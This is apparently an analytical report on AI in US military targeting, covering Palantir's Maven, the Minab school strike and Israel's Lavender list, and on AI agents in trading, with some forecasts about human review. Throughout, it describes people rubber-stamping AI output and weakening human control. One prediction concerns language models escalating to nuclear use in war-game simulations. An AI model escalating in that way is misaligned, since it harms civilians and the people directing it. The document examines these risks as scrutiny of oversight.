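- If reviewing an AI system's work costs more than producing it, organisations will cut the review even when nobody is in a hurry. Take companies that in 2026 had a person check every AI output in some task that could wait a day, and that no law required to do so. By the end of 2030, at least half of them will check fewer than one output in five. If most still check everything, cost is a weaker pressure than the history of trading suggests.
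- If researchers repeat Payne's games with the same models but don't give either side a goal or reward it for gaining territory, the share of games with nuclear use will fall from 95% to below 50%. A few hundred games would be enough to test this. If the share stays above 50%, the models themselves are probably responsible for more of the escalation than League and Dawson suspect.

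## Does the use of AI in targeting and trading follow the same pattern?

American forces used AI to help plan thousands of strikes on Iran in 2026, while trading firms still give AI agents mostly low-risk work. Targeting is therefore the better test of whether the older pattern is repeating. In that pattern, faster rivals leave people less time to make a decision, until people hand it to a machine.

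### What does Maven do?

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, collects military data from many sources and shows it on a digital map. By March 2026 every American regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, wanted to give it stable funding and make AI central to linking sensors with weapons.

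Programs search satellite pictures and drone video for objects such as missile launchers, and Maven shows the results alongside older intelligence records. Analysts use this material to build a file on each possible target. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven but does not directly create targets, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

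People then approve each target in several steps. Analysts are supposed to confirm that a building matches its description in the file. Lawyers advise on whether an attack would be legal, a commander decides whether to carry it out, and a crew launches the weapon. This seems to be what Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, meant when he told senators that "humans make decisions", according to a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News. Legal experts told CNN that the speed of AI raised new questions about when a person must be involved. The law makes commanders responsible for strikes but doesn't explicitly limit where they may use AI in the steps before one.

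Each step depends on the one before. A commander who opens a file labelled "naval base" can judge whether a naval base is worth attacking, but can't tell whether the label is still correct unless an analyst has rechecked it.

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 2,000 in the first six days, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said the effort was nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Keating writes that Maven made the first day's barrage possible.

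Planners can prepare attacks on fixed buildings long in advance, so a rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show that people had too little time to judge each one. If an analyst needs an hour to check a building against recent pictures, 25 analysts could check 1,000 buildings in one 40-hour week. The United States and Israel started the war, so they had some choice about how long to spend on such checks.

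### Why did missiles hit a school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

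The school stood beside, or perhaps within, a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to an outdated target record from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), Just Security reported. Newer pictures could have exposed the mistake. Satellite images show separate entrances added by early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

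According to the Oman Observer, military intelligence officers are expected to check old records against imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated more on Iran's missiles than on its navy, which may be why nobody had corrected this record.

The software that planners used to develop targets also warned them to reverify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that people repeatedly ignored these warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

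Bad data and poor checking are therefore the best-documented causes. Haste is less certain, because the evidence comes from unnamed sources, but it would explain why people skipped a check that their own software had prompted them to make. Iran's speed does not appear as a cause in any of these accounts. Planners often have good reason to hit many targets at once, before the enemy can move its aircraft or missiles. That reason is much weaker for a building, because it can't be moved while someone checks a recent picture.

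AI's contribution is harder to determine. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had played a part, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline goes too far in attributing the mistake to AI alone. Planners have also made such mistakes without AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA chose the wrong building, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

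AI can make an existing error rate deadlier by increasing the number of targets. Suppose one target file in 500 has an outdated label. A force that attacks 50 targets a day will hit a wrong building about once every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about two wrong buildings a day, unless checking grows as fast as the target list.

AI could also have caught the error, for example by comparing each file with recent satellite pictures and flagging a playground. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. Whether this helps will depend on what happens after a warning. In 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked through hundreds of warnings but could not override the bank's fixed limits. The equivalent in targeting would be a rule that keeps a building off the list until someone has examined a recent picture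 of it.

Nobody has published how many of the first day's other targets were wrong or how many mistakes Maven helped analysts catch. The Minab strike alone therefore can't show whether AI raised or lowered the error rate.

Investigators sent their findings to the regional command in April, but an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had still given no final account in early July. Human Rights Watch had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require (*Iran*, 2026).

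### The Chinese ship and the Lavender list

Much less is known about the false intelligence report that led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship during the same war. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", and one believed the incident "almost started a war". The documented causes are bad information and late checking. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the mistake.

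Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report doesn't explain how the analyst used AI. The analyst may have believed a wrong answer from a program, or may have made the mistake first and used AI to write it up. Keating's account mentions no deadline, so there is no good reason yet to blame speed.

A clearer report of careless approval comes from the magazine *+972*, which wrote that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas in Gaza. They did this despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At that rate, an officer who approved all 1,000 names on a list could approve about 100 wrong ones.

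The documented problem with Lavender is that people checked it poorly despite its known errors. Pressure to attack quickly may have made this worse, but striking a suspect on a list doesn't require a decision within seconds, as intercepting a missile does. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly said that a human's approval might not be enough to give people control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

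### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It bans no particular weapon, as Horowitz told Breaking Defense when the revision came out, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), a weapon must also work as intended, operate within geographical limits, allow people to stop it and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them.

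The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this senior review. Supervised systems such as Phalanx qualify if they protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases from attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and if they select objects such as missiles as targets, not people. The exemption rests on the argument from speed, since an incoming weapon limits the time to respond. The directive's other requirements still apply to these systems.

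The directive was written for weapons, so it applies much less to software that helps people choose targets. The Minab strike would not have needed the directive's senior review, because a crew fired ordinary cruise missiles at a place that people had approved. The think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat the software itself as a weapon system when it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. A House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, called this a "big change".

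On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the expected date for the new version, but the Pentagon appears not to have published one by early December.

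The order gives some hint of what may change. It omits the directive's phrase about human judgment and calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a person only on the loop would meet that definition.

A change in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine supports the same conclusion. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's article based on a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved the new doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and SoftwareSeni presents this as a change that has already happened.

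Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026), part of a Russian state news agency, also relayed press reports about the doctrine but described the change as a possibility. It said people start every action under the current rules, but the speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. A spokesman for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision followed years of study.

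The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require autonomous systems to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Parts of it come from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026), which would require that operators get enough information about a weapon's "decision logic" to understand and control it.

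The draft would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register could be the draft's most useful part, because warnings about Patriot's faults never reached the crews who needed them. But the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

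### The case for fielding AI weapons faster

Advocates of faster fielding want troops to receive new weapons sooner, which is different from wanting weapons that react faster. The White House order argues that bureaucracy has slowed American adoption of AI while rivals have deployed autonomous weapons "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It also says that AI can protect American troops and make attacks more precise, with less harm to civilians. If that is right, delaying adoption also leads to deaths.

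Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace people with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically.

CSIS makes a more practical argument. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that can finish its task alone is still useful. Armed forces also want far more drones than they could find pilots for. If one operator supervises 20 drones and all of them find a target in the same minute, the operator has three seconds for each decision, even though no single drone is especially fast.

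The Pentagon is reorganising around such numbers. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The Pentagon aims to nominate the command's first permanent commander by 7 January and to have it begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

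The new command's stated mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper equipment. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its existing autonomous warfare group in 2027, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts.

The case for faster fielding is strongest for defences against drones. Attacking drones may arrive with little warning, the defences usually target machines, and soldiers are exposed until they have them. Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) describes guidance Hegseth issued in November to reform the Pentagon's long approval process for such defences.

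The argument about rivals is weaker, because both sides may hurry if they believe it, even if it is false. Faster fielding may also leave testers less time to find faults. The Office of Senator Gallego warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians. The country where it happened might then expel American forces. Ordinary testing could miss this danger. The weapon would make more mistakes where they did the most harm, so its average error rate in tests would understate the risk.

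The Pentagon has also tried to remove limits set by its suppliers. In February and March 2026 it took what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The June order required agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Commanders have good reason to fear losing such a system during a war, but a supplier's refusal had been one of the few outside checks on how the military uses AI.

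International rules could weaken the argument that rivals leave a country no choice. The Cipher Brief reported that 156 countries backed a UN General Assembly resolution on the dangers of an autonomous arms race, but the United States declined to support it. The United States cited the need to stay ahead of China and Russia. In November 2026, governments decided at the UN to draft rules on autonomous weapons.

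Governments may find it easier to agree on wording than on what the wording requires. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase is more specific than the nuclear pledges about how much time or information a person must have.

### What AI agents do in trading

Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in this June speech that firms' use of AI could change quickly. An AI agent can carry out a series of steps by itself, so it could devise a trading strategy and then execute it.

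Competition for speed gives firms little reason to use agents built on large language models to execute trades. A large language model usually takes seconds to answer, whereas the fastest trading programs react within millionths of a second. Agents are more likely to compete with the analysts and fund managers who take hours or days to decide what to buy. Firms would adopt agents for that work because they were cheaper or better at it.

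Breeden's main worry about agents in trading is herding, in which many agents respond to the same event in the same way and make a price move larger. Suppose ten firms each use an agent that has a 10% chance of selling after a doubtful piece of news. If the agents decide independently, at least five will sell about one time in 600. If all ten use the same model and it always gives them the same answer, they will all sell one time in ten. The average amount of selling is the same, but large sales are far more common.

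Herding requires agents to reach similar decisions, but they don't have to reach them quickly. Ten agents that each took an hour to decide could still all sell. Language models, however, aren't always consistent. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested on nuclear policy often answered the same question differently when asked again. This inconsistency would be alarming in a military adviser, but it could make herding less likely among traders.

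The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are studying herding through Project Logos. They place agents based on language models in a simulated market to find out which design features lead the agents to act alike. Breeden gave no results, so herding among AI traders is still a reasonable fear with little evidence behind it.

Breeden, speaking about payments as well as trading, also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent's action "is unlikely to be realistic". Shoppers mostly use AI for recommendations and still make the purchase themselves, but companies are working to automate the purchase too, so that a customer could ask an agent to "refill my fridge". People would hand over such decisions for convenience, without rivals pressuring them to act faster.

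### Could a kill switch stop faulty AI traders?

Breeden asked whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a design.

One difficulty with a market-wide switch is deciding when to use it, because the exchange sees a firm's orders but not the reasoning behind them. If many agents sell after bad news, the agents may be faulty or the news may justify the selling. A switch triggered by falling prices would work much like the trading halts that exchanges already have.

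When market makers withdrew in the 2010 flash crash, they removed buyers when the market most needed them. If AI agents came to supply a large share of the offers to buy, a switch that stopped only those agents could have the same effect. Stopping everyone would avoid this but would interrupt trading for firms whose systems were working properly.

Breeden also suggests including public goals among the agents' own. For example, an agent might accept a slightly lower profit to avoid selling into a collapsing market. A firm would have little reason to do this alone, since it would earn less while its rivals sold first. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same of every firm, as the SEC did when it banned unchecked orders in 2010.

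The Bank already runs exercises in which financial firms respond to a crisis over several rounds as they learn what others have done. Simulations with AI agents could repeat such a crisis thousands of times, which would help reveal rare failures. These simulations would be most useful if their agents resembled the ones firms use, but firms may be unwilling to share details of their agents.

### Which of these cases match the older ones?

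The table compares the recent evidence with the older cases.

| Observation | Does it match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting doctrine cites fast wars and rivals' AI | Yes, in its reasoning | Officials expect to need more autonomy, but people still start each action |
| People ignored warnings before the Minab strike | Partly | Knight Capital and Citigroup also missed or dismissed warnings, but no enemy set the deadline |
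| Palantir changed Maven after the strike | Yes | Patriot and Aegis software also changed after a visible disaster |
| Armed forces want drones that work without a radio link | No | Jamming and cost are the main reasons |
| Trading firms use agents mostly for research | No | This work isn't part of the race for speed |
| A false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship | Too little evidence | Nobody has explained publicly how the analyst used AI |
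| AI traders might all sell together | Too little evidence | Project Logos is still studying it |

The Iran war adds a kind of time pressure that was less important in the older cases. A ship's crew has little time because a missile is coming, whereas target analysts can run short of time because software produces more files than they can check. Their commanders can relieve this pressure without an agreement with the enemy, by attacking fewer targets or assigning more people to check them. Commanders may still be reluctant to do either if they believe a slower campaign would lead to more deaths on their own side.

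Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, where journalists, investigators and legislators can expose some mistakes. Much less is public about how China and Russia use AI to choose targets. American officials may be right that their rivals accept less human control, but the public record doesn't show whether this has made them faster.
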